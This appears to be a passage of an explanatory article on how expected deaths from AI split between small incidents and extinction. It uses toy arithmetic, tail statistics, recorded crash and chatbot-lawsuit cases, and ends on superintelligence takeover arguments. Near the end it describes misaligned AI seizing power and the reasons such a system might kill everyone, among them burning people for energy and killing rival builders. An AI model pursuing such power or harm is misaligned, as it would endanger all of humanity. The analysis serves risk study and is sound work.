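# Whether expected deaths from AI are dominated by the extreme tail

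## What it means for expected deaths to lie in the tail

Expected deaths from artificial intelligence (AI) are the sum, over every disaster AI might cause in some period, of the number of people the disaster would kill multiplied by the chance that it happens. Insurers and engineers who assess dams and nuclear reactors make the same kind of calculation. The answer for AI is contentious because the possible disasters range from a single fatal car crash to human extinction, and nobody has observed the upper end of that range. Some researchers expect AI either to turn out tolerably well or to kill nearly everyone, which means almost all expected deaths come from extinction. Others think that catastrophes that kill a large part of humanity, but not all of it, account for much of the total. Still others argue from the history of disasters that extinction by AI is too improbable to contribute much.

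The severity distribution gives the probability of AI disasters of each size, measured in deaths. Its tail contains the very large disasters, which are usually very rare. Expected deaths lie in the tail when these disasters account for most of them. These are gross deaths, before subtracting any lives that AI may save through better medicine or safer roads.

### Sizes of disaster

A mid-scale disaster kills between about a thousand people and 10% of humanity, or 800 million in a world of 8 billion. The top of this range is about 800,000 times the bottom. If an AI system running a region's power grid shut it down during a cold spell and killed several thousand people, the disaster would fall near the bottom.

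A partial catastrophe kills at least 10% of humanity but not everyone or nearly everyone. An example is a pandemic that kills 2 billion people, caused by a pathogen that terrorists designed with the help of an AI model.

In a total outcome, everyone or nearly everyone dies. In the usual AI example, misaligned AI systems (systems with goals that their developers did not intend) seize effectively all power from humans. They then kill the humans or destroy what they need to live. Forecasters define "nearly everyone" differently. One common threshold is fewer than 5,000 survivors, and another is a 95% fall in population, which would leave 400 million people alive. The number of survivors could determine whether civilisation recovers, but the choice of threshold has little effect on a count of deaths, since 7.6 billion is only 5% less than 8 billion.

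### A worked example

Suppose that over the next century AI causes 100 separate accidents that kill 10,000 people each. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance of one disaster that kills 100 million people, and a 1% chance that all 8 billion people die. These numbers are made up to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Outcome over a century | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Share of total |
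|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 accidents, 10,000 deaths each | Certain | 1 million | 1 million | 1.2% |
| One very large disaster | 5% | 100 million | 5 million | 5.8% |
| Everyone dies | 1% | 8 billion | 80 million | 93.0% |
| All outcomes | | | 86 million | 100% |

The total outcome is the least likely in the table, but it accounts for 80 million of the 86 million expected deaths. This is because it would kill 80 times as many people as the very large disaster and is only five times less likely.

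The 86 million is an average over possible centuries. If the two big disasters are independent, neither happens in about 94% of cases and AI kills 1 million people, and there is no case in which it kills 86 million. The sum also includes some overlap, since people can die only once and an early extinction would prevent later accidents, but correcting for this would change the total by less than 0.1%.

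Both of the smaller lines are mid-scale disasters, because 100 million people are 1.25% of humanity. The example therefore has nothing in the band for partial catastrophes, which raises the tail's share. Adding a 3% chance of a catastrophe that kills 1 billion would add 30 million expected deaths and cut the total outcome's share of expected deaths from 93% to 69%.

How likely does a total outcome have to be before it dominates? Write *q* for its probability, *N* for the number of people alive and *S* for the expected deaths from everything smaller. The total outcome contributes *q* × *N* expected deaths, so its share of the sum is *qN* / (*qN* + *S*). That share reaches one half when *qN* equals *S*, that is, when

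*q* = *S* / *N* = 6 million / 8 billion = 0.00075, or 0.075%.

This is the break-even probability, at which extinction contributes as many expected deaths as all smaller disasters combined. In the example it is 0.075%, or about 1 in 1,333, and below that the smaller disasters account for most of the expected deaths. Someone who finds a 1% chance of extinction absurdly high could lower it to 0.1% and still get 8 million expected deaths from extinction, against 6 million from everything else.

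The break-even probability rises with *S*, which depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they become larger (a decline often described by a power law). In the example, the 3% chance of a billion deaths raises *S* to 36 million and the break-even probability to 0.45%. Two people who agree on the probability of extinction can therefore disagree about where expected deaths lie because they differ about the middle of the distribution.

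### Likelihood, share and importance

The sentence "extinction is the main risk from AI" can mean several things. It can mean that extinction is likely, which is false in the example, since humanity survives 99 times out of 100. It can also mean that extinction accounts for most of the expected deaths, which is true in the example. Or it can mean that extinction matters most and deserves the most concern, money or effort.

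People often confuse these meanings. To show that extinction contributes few expected deaths, a critic has to show that its probability is below break-even, not just that it is improbable. And a 93% share of expected deaths is not a reason to expect extinction.

Whether expected deaths lie in the tail depends only on the tail's share of those deaths, but how important the tail is also depends on other considerations. A government might accept the 93% figure and still spend first on preventing accidents, because engineers know how to prevent accidents and have little idea how to lower the chance of extinction. A philosopher might put the share at 10% and still rank extinction first, because it would also prevent the lives of future people.

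### Deaths recorded so far

The lower end of the distribution includes actual deaths, but there is no agreed count of them. The best-known collections of AI harms count events rather than deaths. The AI Incident Database, a public index of "harms or near harms", had reached incident number 1828 by mid-November 2026. Its front page at the time listed an attempt by AI agents to exploit a research organisation's website, a doctored video of a Slovenian surgeon, a misuse of patient data, a romance scam and an autonomous bus that hit a stone wall without injuring anyone. None of these involved a death. The OECD's monitor listed about 18,935 "incidents and hazards" that month, all drawn from news reports.

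Growth in such totals is weak evidence about deaths. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. But about half of recently reported incidents involve systems that generate video, voice or images, according to an MIT tracker that uses a language model to classify the database's entries and rate their severity. The tracker's maintainers warn that voluntary reporting biases the sample and that some of the model's ratings will differ from those of human experts.

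Road traffic has the closest thing to official figures. In the United States, the *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes to NHTSA, the national road-safety regulator. It covers vehicles with automated driving or "Level 2" driver assistance, in which the car steers and brakes while a human supervises. Companies must report a driver-assistance crash if the system was active within 30 seconds of impact and someone was hurt or killed or a vehicle had to be towed. Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 of these driver-assistance reports, about 85% of the total, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026), an investigation for the trade site Electrek. In *Tesla's record month* (2026), Lambert counted 236 Tesla crashes for July 2026 alone, four of them fatal.

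Totals for Tesla deaths vary by source. The Dawn Project (2026), a group that campaigns against Tesla's self-driving software, reads the regulator's data as showing 59 deaths in 3,069 crashes since 2021. An anonymous website, Tesla Death, uses press reports that go back further and lists 104 deaths involving Autopilot and six involving the more advanced Full Self-Driving. Both totals count deaths that involved the software, whether or not it caused them. A system that was on half a minute before a crash may have had nothing to do with it, and a driver who ignored the road may share the blame with software that encouraged inattention.

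An AI system can be involved in a crash without causing it. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026), a federal analysis of fully automated vehicles, examined 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. In about 60% of the crashes that happened with the system engaged, the automated vehicle was standing still. In 97% of the rear-end collisions, the other vehicle ran into the automated one. These were mostly minor crashes involving a different technology, so the percentages do not apply to fatal Tesla crashes, but they show that a count of "crashes involving AI" should not be read as a count of crashes caused by AI.

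The data have errors in both directions. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) told the regulator that it had to discard 25% of the unique records in its own study of highly automated vehicles, because the event took place off public roads, a human was driving or there was no crash. It also asked for the mileage figures needed for a fair comparison with human drivers. NHTSA cautions that many cars with driver assistance have a limited ability to record whether the system was on, so some relevant crashes may never enter the data. Lambert found that Tesla blacks out the narrative in 99.9% of its reports, so outsiders can seldom settle a particular case.

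The dispute over chatbots is about what led a person to act. In *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (Frances, 2026), the psychiatrist Joe Pierre counts at least ten known lawsuits by the end of 2025 against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI. They concern ten people, seven of whom died by suicide. More suits followed in 2026, some over killings. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* describes one by the widow of a man who died in a shooting at Florida State University. The accused gunman had consulted ChatGPT, and the causal chain in that case runs through another person's decision to kill.

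These are allegations, and the companies contest them. After the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued in 2025, OpenAI attributed the harm to his misuse of the product. PolitiFact's *Chatbots’ ‘friend’-like qualities draw scrutiny* reports that the company also pointed to risk factors for suicide that long predated his use of ChatGPT. Another suit concerns Bowen Wan, who died in February 2026 from complications of epilepsy after allegedly reducing her medication on ChatGPT's advice. Business Standard's *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?* discusses her case alongside two experiments on chatbots that flatter or agree too readily, and notes that neither experiment proves this behaviour caused her death. Such deaths are hard to count because a death belongs in the count only if the person would otherwise have lived, which cannot be established from a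 chat log.

Attributing a single wartime event to AI could change the whole tally. A May 2026 entry in the OECD monitor refers to a target-recognition error by a US military AI system that reportedly killed more than 160 civilians in Iran. The entry rests on press accounts, and the OECD states that the monitor's contents do not represent its official views. If the report is right, and if the software made the error rather than the officers who relied on it, that event caused more deaths than either Tesla tally includes.

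None of these events killed close to 1,000 people, the threshold for a mid-scale disaster. The bitter disputes over attribution therefore matter little to where expected deaths lie. Even if small incidents killed 1,000 people a year for a century, they would add only 100,000 deaths to the 6 million in the worked example and raise the break-even probability from 0.075% to 0.076%.

### Deaths and existential catastrophe

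Much of the writing on extreme AI risk concerns existential catastrophe, which is not the same as a very large number of deaths. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Greaves (2023) first considers defining it as premature human extinction, but finds that this leaves out similarly bad cases. She prefers definitions based on value, in which an existential catastrophe is roughly an event that destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. She suggests that either 50% or 90% would be a reasonable reading of "a large fraction".

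On such a definition, an event can be an existential catastrophe without killing anyone. Greaves describes a totalitarian government that takes over the world and uses powerful AI to make its rule permanent. Only the inner circle knows this, and everyone else goes on hoping to overthrow the government. A takeover by AI systems that kept humans alive but permanently without power could be a similar catastrophe. Neither would add to expected deaths unless the new rulers also killed people.

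A disaster can also kill many people without being an existential catastrophe. One that killed 100 million people would add heavily to a count of deaths, yet humanity might recover fully and lose little of its long-run future. On Greaves's account, even human extinction need not be an existential catastrophe if the AI systems that replaced humanity went on to create large numbers of beings with good lives. A count of deaths would still include all 8 billion people killed.

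Multiplying the probability of existential catastrophe, or of takeover, by 8 billion therefore doesn't give expected deaths. If the chance of takeover were 10%, and half of all takeovers killed everyone while the other half killed no one, expected deaths from takeover would be 400 million, not 800 million. The calculation also needs the chance that people die given that they have lost control, which forecasts of takeover or existential catastrophe often omit.

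## How the shape of the severity distribution decides where deaths lie

A disaster that kills ten times as many people as another adds more to expected deaths unless it is at least ten times less likely. Expected deaths therefore come mostly from the largest disasters if probability falls slowly as death tolls rise, even though those disasters almost never happen, and mostly from the smallest disasters if probability falls quickly.

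### From probability to expected deaths

The worked example above allowed only three death tolls. Real tolls can take any value, so statisticians use a probability density, *p*(*x*). The chance that a disaster kills between *x* and *x* + *dx* people, where *dx* is small, is *p*(*x*) × *dx*. Disasters of that size contribute *x* × *p*(*x*) × *dx* expected deaths, and adding up these contributions over a range of tolls gives the expected deaths from that range.

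The expected deaths from a tenfold range of severity depend on severity times probability density times the width of the range. The width grows in proportion to severity. The range from 1 to 10 million deaths covers 9 million possible tolls, and the range from 10 to 100 million covers 90 million. The contributions of tenfold ranges therefore scale with *x*² × *p*(*x*), where *x* is severity and *p*(*x*) is its density. Using *x* × *p*(*x*) instead can mislead, because it gives expected deaths per unit of severity and can fall steadily while larger disasters contribute more and more.

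### Four shapes

Two curves can be drawn on a chart with death tolls along the bottom in tenfold steps, from a thousand to 8 billion. One shows the probability of a disaster in each step. The other shows the expected deaths from each step, which is the probability multiplied by the toll.

With a thin-tailed distribution, disasters cluster around a typical size, and the probability of much larger ones falls steeply. The deaths curve peaks at a slightly higher toll than the events curve, then falls steeply too. If tolls follow an exponential distribution (a standard thin-tailed curve) with a mean of 10,000, disasters that kill more than 100,000 people account for 0.05% of expected deaths, and those that kill more than a million account for almost none. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, class deaths from car accidents and falls from ladders as thin-tailed and warn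 against comparing them with deaths from pandemics.

Events that follow a power law have no typical size. If both axes run in tenfold steps, the events curve is a straight line sloping down. The deaths curve is also straight but tilted upwards relative to the events curve, because each step to the right multiplies the number of deaths per event by ten. Depending on how steep the events line is, the deaths line may slope down, run flat or climb all the way to the right-hand edge.

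In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve. On the chart, with a linear vertical axis, events form one bell and expected deaths form another of the same width further to the right. The distance between them can be very large.

A two-peaked distribution has one peak among small disasters, little or nothing in the middle, and another at or near the death of everyone. Almost all expected deaths come from the second peak. For example, if there is a 99% chance of 10,000 deaths and a 1% chance of 8 billion, the second peak accounts for 99.99% of expected deaths. Researchers who expect AI either to turn out tolerably well or to kill nearly everyone have this shape in mind.

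Insurers care about these shapes because they determine the price of cover and can make it impossible to sell. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, argues that if developers make little effort to control extreme risks, losses could become heavy-tailed, with rare, severe events dominating expected loss. When one loss can exceed the rest of an insurer's book, each new policy adds exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premium. The paper concerns financial losses and presents heavy tails only as a possibility, so it gives no evidence about how AI deaths are distributed.

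### The power law and the threshold of one

The power law is the standard reference case because the answer turns on a single number. Let *L* be the death toll of the smallest disaster in the count. Under a power law, the chance that a disaster kills more than *x* people is

(*L* / *x*)^*a*

where *a* is the tail index. With an index of 1, disasters above 10 million deaths are ten times rarer than disasters above 1 million. With an index of 0.6 they are only about four times rarer, and with 1.6 they are about 40 times rarer. A smaller index means a heavier tail.

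The expected deaths follow in a few steps. The density is the rate at which this chance falls as *x* rises:

*p*(*x*) = *a* × *L*^*a* / *x*^(*a*+1)

Multiplying by the death toll removes one power of *x*:

*x* × *p*(*x*) = *a* × *L*^*a* / *x*^*a*

Let *H* be the cap, the largest possible death toll. Integrating from *x* up to *H* gives the expected deaths from disasters larger than *x*. If *a* is not equal to 1, this is

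*a* × *L*^*a* × (*H*^(1−*a*) − *x*^(1−*a*)) / (1−*a*)

The expected deaths from all disasters are the same expression with *L* in place of *x* inside the brackets. Dividing one by the other cancels the constants and leaves the share of expected deaths from disasters larger than *x*:

share above *x* = (*H*^(1−*a*) − *x*^(1−*a*)) / (*H*^(1−*a*) − *L*^(1−*a*))

When *a* is exactly 1 the integral produces logarithms instead, and the share is ln(*H*/*x*) / ln(*H*/*L*).

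The table applies the formula to disasters that kill between 1 million and 8 billion people. The percentages are calculated from the formula and use no data on AI.

| Deaths in one disaster | Index 0.6 | Index 1 | Index 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million to 8 million | 3.7% | 23.1% | 71.6% |
| 8 million to 80 million | 9.8% | 25.6% | 21.6% |
| 80 million to 800 million | 24.6% | 25.6% | 5.4% |
| Over 800 million (10% of humanity) | 61.9% | 25.6% | 1.4% |

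An index of 1 gives every tenfold band the same share, except that the lowest band gets slightly less because it spans only a factor of eight. *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, by the economist Hanson (2007), uses earthquakes as an example of this midpoint. Their energy has an index of about 1, so earthquakes with energies between *E* and 2*E* release about as much energy in total as those between half of *E* and *E*, because there are half as many of them and each releases twice as much.

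When the index is below 1, each tenfold band contributes more expected deaths than the band below it. At an index of 0.6, each band contributes 10^0.4, or about 2.5, times as much as the one below, and the top band accounts for 62% of expected deaths. When the index is above 1, each band contributes less than the one below it, and at 1.6 it contributes about a quarter as much. Published indices for wars, terrorist attacks and pandemics fall on both sides of 1.

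With an index of 0.6, each tenfold range of death tolls contributes 2.5 times as many expected deaths as the range below it. Severity times density falls to a quarter when the toll rises tenfold, but the range is ten times as wide. Looking at density alone therefore understates how much the larger tolls contribute.

#### Top-heavy by number, bottom-heavy by size

When the index is just above 1, a minority of disasters still causes most deaths. The equivalent index for wealth in the United States is about 1.1. Newman calculates in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that, with this index, the richest 20% of people hold about 86% of the money. If disasters followed the same curve with no cap, the deadliest 20% would cause about 86% of deaths.

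The deadliest 20% of disasters can cause most of the deaths even when the index is above 1 and small disasters dominate, because that group is chosen by rank and can include fairly small disasters. With an index of 1.1 and a smallest disaster of 1 million deaths, the deadliest 20% are those that kill more than about 4.3 million people, and most of them kill far less than a tenth of humanity. A finding that a few events cause most of the deaths therefore doesn't show whether those events are close to extinction.

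#### The choice of smallest disaster

The table starts at 1 million deaths, but mid-scale disasters start at about a thousand. Extending the same power laws down to 1,000 deaths lowers the share of expected deaths from disasters that kill over 10% of humanity from 62% to 60% for an index of 0.6, from 26% to 14% for an index of 1, and from 1.4% to 0.02% for an index of 1.6. The starting point matters much more when the tail is light, because most expected deaths then come from disasters just above it. Two analysts who agree on an index of 1.6 could report tail shares 60 times apart because one of them left out small disasters.

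#### One symbol, several meanings

Papers report different quantities for the tail, so a published figure may not be the tail index. Newman's alpha is the exponent of *x* in the density, which is one more than the tail index. His alpha of 1.80 for wars therefore means a tail index of 0.80, and his dividing line is 2 rather than 1. Other authors use alpha for the tail index itself. For pandemics, Cirillo and Taleb report a shape parameter of 1.62, which is the reciprocal of the tail index, so the index is about 0.62.

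Mistaking a power law's density exponent for its tail index, which is one lower, can reverse a conclusion. If disasters kill between 1 million and 8 billion people, a tail index of 0.62 puts 60% of expected deaths in disasters that kill over a tenth of humanity. Using the density exponent of 1.62 as the tail index would put that share at 1.2%.

### What happens at the cap

A pure power law has no upper limit, and if its index is 1 or less, its mean is infinite. An infinite mean makes no sense for deaths because, as Cirillo and Taleb point out, no disease can kill more people than are alive. A model of deaths therefore has to move the probability that the curve puts above 8 billion, roughly the world's population, to 8 billion or below.

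*On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) describes three ways to handle the cap of 8 billion deaths. The first, truncation, stops the curve at the cap and spreads the leftover probability over all smaller events, as in the table of bands. The second assigns the leftover probability to the cap itself, so a disaster strong enough to kill 20 billion people is counted as killing the 8 billion who exist. The third, Taleb and Cirillo's own method, stretches the scale near the cap so that 8 billion deaths corresponds to infinity, fits an unbounded power law on the stretched scale, and converts the result back.

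Piling up creates a point mass, which is a probability attached to one exact outcome, here the death of everyone. Its size is the chance that the uncapped curve exceeds *H*, or (*L*/*H*)^*a*, and its contribution to expected deaths is *H* times that. Write *R* for the ratio *H*/*L*. The share of expected deaths that comes from the point mass is then

(1−*a*) × *R*^(1−*a*) / (*R*^(1−*a*) − *a*)

or 1 / (1 + ln *R*) when the index is exactly 1. If the index is below 1 and *R* is large, the *a* subtracted in the denominator hardly matters and the share approaches 1 − *a*. A power law with an index of 0.6 that piles up at the cap will therefore always get roughly 40% of its expected deaths from extinction, provided that the smallest disaster is small compared with humanity.

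The next table again uses arithmetic to compare the two treatments for disasters that kill at least 1 million people. Truncation assigns zero probability to a death toll of exactly 100%, so its column counts disasters that kill at least 95% of humanity.

| Tail index | Piled up: chance that a disaster kills everyone | Piled up: share of expected deaths from that point | Truncated: share from disasters that kill at least 95% |
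|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.46% | 41% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 0.0125% | 10% | 0.6% |
| 1.6 | 0.00006% | 0.2% | 0.01% |

For an index of 0.6, the truncated and piled-up curves differ in density by less than half a percent at every toll below 8 billion. Yet total outcomes, taken here as at least 95% dead, supply 2% of expected deaths under truncation and 42% under piling up, where they include the point mass as well as the thin slice just below it. Partial catastrophes supply 60% and 35% respectively. Both treatments put most expected deaths in disasters that kill over a tenth of humanity, but they differ on whether those disasters leave billions of survivors or none.

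The effect is large in real data too. *Moments of undersampled distributions* (Corral, 2024) calculates the average death toll of epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people, using the pandemic index of 0.62 and a cap of 8 billion. Truncation gives 18.3 million. Piling up gives 29.9 million, of which nearly 40% comes from the point at 8 billion. Taleb and Cirillo's stretching method gives 26.5 million.

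Taleb and Cirillo present their method as a smooth alternative to cutting the distribution off abruptly at the maximum toll. Corral correctly shows that it is smooth only in the probability of exceeding a given toll. The density rises towards infinity as the toll approaches the whole population, so the method in effect moves most of the probability beyond the maximum to tolls close to extinction. He also calls the result "unphysical" because, he argues, nothing justifies so high a probability of an epidemic that kills essentially everybody. That objection depends on how epidemics spread, and it may not apply to a disaster whose cause seeks out survivors.

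#### Why the power law has to break before the cap

Under a power law, a tenfold increase in deaths makes disasters rarer by the same factor whether the increase is from 1 million to 10 million or from 800 million to 8 billion. But a disaster that approaches the size of the human population faces limits that smaller ones don't. For example, an epidemic runs short of people to infect, and those who remain are disproportionately hard to reach.

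Corral uses the physics of finite systems to make this precise. In percolation, a simple model of spread across a flat grid, the size of the largest outbreaks grows as the grid's width to the power 1.896, while the total number of sites grows as the width squared. A grid ten times as wide has 100 times as many sites, but its largest outbreaks are only about 79 times as big. The largest outbreaks therefore cover a smaller fraction of a larger system, so the whole population is a poor guess for where the power law ends. If the curve instead starts to fall off exponentially at a scale of a tenth of the world's population, Corral's average toll drops from 18.3 million to 6.6 million, and at a hundredth it drops to 2.7 million.

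Hanson gets a different kind of break from differences between people. In his hard cutoff, whether someone dies depends only on the strength of the disaster, so a strong enough disaster kills everyone. His soft cutoff allows people to vary in wealth, health, location and stockpiles, and some survive almost anything. He writes it as

1/*D* = 1/*S* + 1/*T*

where *D* is the number of deaths, *T* is the population and *S* is the number that the disaster would kill according to the power law. For small disasters *D* is almost equal to *S*. A disaster with *S* equal to the whole population kills half of it.

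With a curve modelled on war deaths, the chance per year that everyone dies is about one in a thousand under the hard cutoff and less than one in three million under the soft cutoff. But a disaster that kills 95% of people causes nearly as many deaths as one that kills everyone. Killing 95% under the soft cutoff takes a disaster 19 times as strong as one that would just kill everybody under the hard cutoff. With the index of 0.41 that Hanson uses for wars, a disaster that strong is only about three times less likely, so the soft cutoff reduces the chance of near-extinction far less than the chance of extinction.

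For an index of 0.6 and a smallest disaster of 1 million deaths, total outcomes account for about 9% of expected deaths under Hanson's soft cutoff, compared with 2% under truncation and 42% under piling up. Hanson notes that someone who cared only about the number killed would worry most about disasters that kill around half of humanity.

Historical data can't show which of these versions is correct. Corral finds that truncation, piling up and the stretching method give nearly the same curve until about 1 billion deaths. Under any of them, a record of 72 epidemics, the size of the dataset behind the pandemic index, would have only about a 1% chance of containing an event that large. He concludes that calculating averages from such data is pointless because the result reflects the model the analyst chose. The split between partial catastrophes and total outcomes also depends almost entirely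 on the assumption about the cap.

### The lognormal case

A heavy tail doesn't have to be a power law. In an earlier paper, *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020), Corral reanalysed the 72 epidemics and found no evidence favouring a power law over the alternatives. Simulated data from a truncated lognormal looked statistically the same as the real record.

Weighting a lognormal by deaths has a neat result. Let *y* be the natural logarithm of the death toll, with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. The density of *y* is proportional to

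exp(−(*y* − *m*)² / 2*s*²)

The death toll is exp(*y*), so weighting by deaths adds *y* to the exponent. Completing the square turns the new exponent into

−(*y* − (*m* + *s*²))² / 2*s*² + a constant

which is a bell curve of the same width with its centre at *m* + *s*². The centre moves up by the variance. In terms of deaths rather than logarithms, the median is multiplied by exp(*s*²).

Suppose the median disaster kills 10,000 people and the log standard deviation is 2.5. About two-thirds of disasters then kill between 800 and 120,000 people. Half of expected deaths come from disasters that kill more than about 5.2 million people, which is the median multiplied by exp(2.5²), or about 518. Only 0.6% of disasters are that large. The mean toll is about 228,000, more than 20 times the median.

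Even so, disasters that kill over 10% of humanity account for only about 2.2% of expected deaths under this curve. But a modest increase in the spread moves expected deaths much further toward the extreme, because the halfway point grows exponentially with the variance. With a log standard deviation of 3, the halfway point rises from 5.2 million to about 81 million deaths, and disasters that kill over 10% of humanity account for about 22% of expected deaths. Both of these new figures ignore the cap, which would lower them somewhat.

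Over a limited range of sizes, a lognormal can look like a heavy power law. The slope of its density corresponds to a tail index that rises with size. In the example, the index is about 0.4 at 100,000 deaths, exactly 1 at 5.2 million and about 2.2 at 8 billion. The deaths curve rises while the index is below 1 and falls once it is above 1, so it peaks at 5.2 million. An analyst who fitted a power law to disasters of around 100,000 deaths and extended it to the cap would wrongly conclude that the largest disasters dominate, when they contribute almost nothing under the true distribution.

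### A separate peak at extinction

The power law determined the size of the point mass at the cap. Extinction can also have a probability that doesn't follow from the power law, because it might happen through a process that has no smaller versions. For example, if misaligned AI systems waited until they could defeat all of humanity at once, there would be no smaller attacks from which to estimate a curve. Statisticians sometimes call such events "dragon kings", meaning events that are larger or more frequent than the rest of the distribution suggests because a different mechanism produces them.

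Such a point mass can be added to a smooth curve. Suppose there is a 10% chance over a century of one disaster, with a death toll drawn from a truncated power law between 1 million and 8 billion, and a separate chance that AI kills everyone. As before, the break-even probability is the expected deaths from everything smaller, which is now the curve, divided by 8 billion. The results are arithmetic from these invented inputs and ignore the small chance that both events happen.

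| Tail index of the curve | Expected deaths from the curve | Break-even probability of extinction | Extinction's share if its probability is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 89 million | 1.1% | 8% |
| 0.6 | 5.3 million | 0.067% | 60% |
| 1 | 0.9 million | 0.011% | 90% |
| 1.6 | 0.27 million | 0.003% | 97% |

The top row shows the limit as the index approaches zero, where every tenfold band is equally likely. No power law with a positive index has a heavier tail, so with these inputs extinction accounts for most expected deaths if its probability is above 1.1%, whatever the curve's index. If the chance of a disaster from the curve were 20% instead of 10%, the break-even probabilities would double.

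The table also shows that a light-tailed curve makes it easier for extinction to dominate, because there are fewer other expected deaths to outweigh. If ordinary AI disasters have an index of 1.6, partial catastrophes on that curve contribute little, but the break-even probability for extinction also falls to about 1 in 30,000. To conclude that expected deaths lie among small disasters, one would still need to argue that the separate chance of extinction is below that threshold.

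Any separate probability of extinction has to come from an account of how the disaster would happen. The arithmetic is not evidence for one, since anyone can make extinction dominate expected deaths by assigning it a large enough probability. The same calculation would work for an undetected asteroid that kills everyone.

Perrier (2025) sketches one such mechanism mathematically in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*. Some property of an AI system, such as its computing resources or its autonomy, varies at random. Below a critical threshold, the system stays in a safe state and the loss is zero or small. Above it, the safe state disappears and the system jumps to a very different one, where losses can be arbitrarily large. The distribution of losses consists of a point mass near zero and a heavy tail. If losses above 8 billion deaths are counted as 8 billion, the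 distribution has a second peak there.

Perrier calls this a toy model and acknowledges that there is little data on AI risk. The model assumes the jump, and the heaviness of the tail depends on further assumptions about how far the system moves past the threshold and how quickly losses grow there. The model shows that a gradual change in an AI system could produce a severity distribution with a gap in it, but not whether real AI systems have such a threshold.

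Some evidence suggests that small AI failures are a poor guide to large ones, although it concerns mistakes in text rather than deaths. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) graded the errors of 21 open-weight language models by severity. It fitted the Gutenberg–Richter law, which seismologists use to relate small earthquakes to large ones, to each model's mild errors and used the resulting curve to predict the number of severe ones. The predictions ranked the models moderately well, but they were far too low for 17 of the 21 models and far too high for none. The paper's explanation is that hard questions raise the rate of errors at every severity, and a curve fitted to mild errors contains no information about how hard the questions will get. An extrapolation from recorded AI deaths would have a similar weakness if future systems took on tasks with much higher stakes. It would also have to extend from incidents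 with at most a few hundred deaths to one with 8 billion.

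## The view that AI outcomes are near-zero or near-total

The argument that deaths from AI would most likely be near zero or near total mainly concerns how a conflict between humanity and a superintelligence would go. A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than people at nearly every mental task.

### A two-peaked forecast

In 2026, one proponent gave a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of the population, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance that it causes extinction or leaves a tiny remnant of humans without any power. The table converts these chances into expected deaths, assuming 1 million deaths in the lowest band, deaths averaging half of humanity in the middle band, and a remnant too small to affect the count.

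| Share of humanity killed | Chance | Average deaths | Expected deaths | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 63% | 1 million | 0.6 million | Under 0.1% |
| 1% to 99% | 8% | 4 billion | 320 million | 12% |
| Everyone or nearly everyone | 29% | 8 billion | 2.32 billion | 88% |

Other assumptions about the averages make little difference. Even if every outcome in the two lower bands caused the maximum number of deaths in its band, the top band would still account for 77% of expected deaths. But "near-zero" is a loose label for the lowest band, which extends to 80 million deaths.

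Total outcomes account for 88% of expected deaths in this forecast, and they would still account for most of them if middle outcomes were considerably more likely. If middle outcomes kill half of humanity on average, total outcomes contribute more expected deaths whenever they are more than half as likely as middle ones, and here they are 3.6 times as likely. For the two to contribute equally, a critic who accepts the 37% chance that more than 1% of humanity dies would have to lower the chance of a total outcome from 29% to about 12% and add the difference to the chance of a middle one.

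The same proponent estimates that a takeover would kill about 89% of humanity on average. This figure is expected deaths (33% of humanity) divided by the 37% chance that more than 1% die, so it assumes every takeover kills more than 1%. A takeover that killed no one would fall in the lowest band, which has a 63% probability. If such takeovers accounted for 10 of those 63 percentage points, the average would drop to 70%, but the top band's share of expected deaths would stay at 88%.

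### Why a takeover might kill everyone

The best-known version of this view is more pessimistic. In *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity as easily as chess programs beat the best human players. Hiscott (2025) explains in *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* that they regard loss of control as the default result of building superhuman AI.

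Their claim applies only if someone builds superintelligence. If the claim is true, the distribution of deaths once superintelligence exists has one peak, at the death of everyone, and the low-death peak consists mostly of futures in which nobody builds it. The proponent of the two-peaked forecast is more hopeful because he thinks a superintelligence might be constrained enough, or well enough aligned with human goals, to kill few people.

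An AI system that could defeat humanity would still need a reason to kill everyone. Soares gives three in *But why would the AI kill us?*, all for an AI that is completely indifferent to people. It could burn living things, including humans, for energy. It could enclose or dismantle the sun to collect its power, which would freeze Earth. And people who had built one superintelligence could build another, so killing them might be easier than guarding against a rival forever. None of these reasons would lead an AI to kill only some people, because a frozen Earth would kill people on every continent and any survivors could still build a rival.

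Soares acknowledges that this argument is only part of the case, because it assumes that the AI is indifferent to people and that more resources would help it reach its goals. A separate argument has to show that the AI won't care about people even slightly. He thinks making it care a little is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

Replying to Soares, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called billions of deaths in a takeover reasonably likely, but "more like a 50% than a 99% chance". He argues that a powerful AI would gain so little from killing people that even a faint preference about their survival would determine whether it killed them. He thinks mass death is reasonably likely mainly because AI systems at war with one another might quickly strip the Earth of resources, and weaker systems might kill many people to win control or to carry out threats. Some of these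 killings could leave survivors, because an AI that makes threats may stop when people give in. Soares suspects that they disagree about how hard it is for one AI to gain a decisive advantage. He expects one to do so quickly enough to keep wars between AI systems short.

### Resistance and collapsing defences

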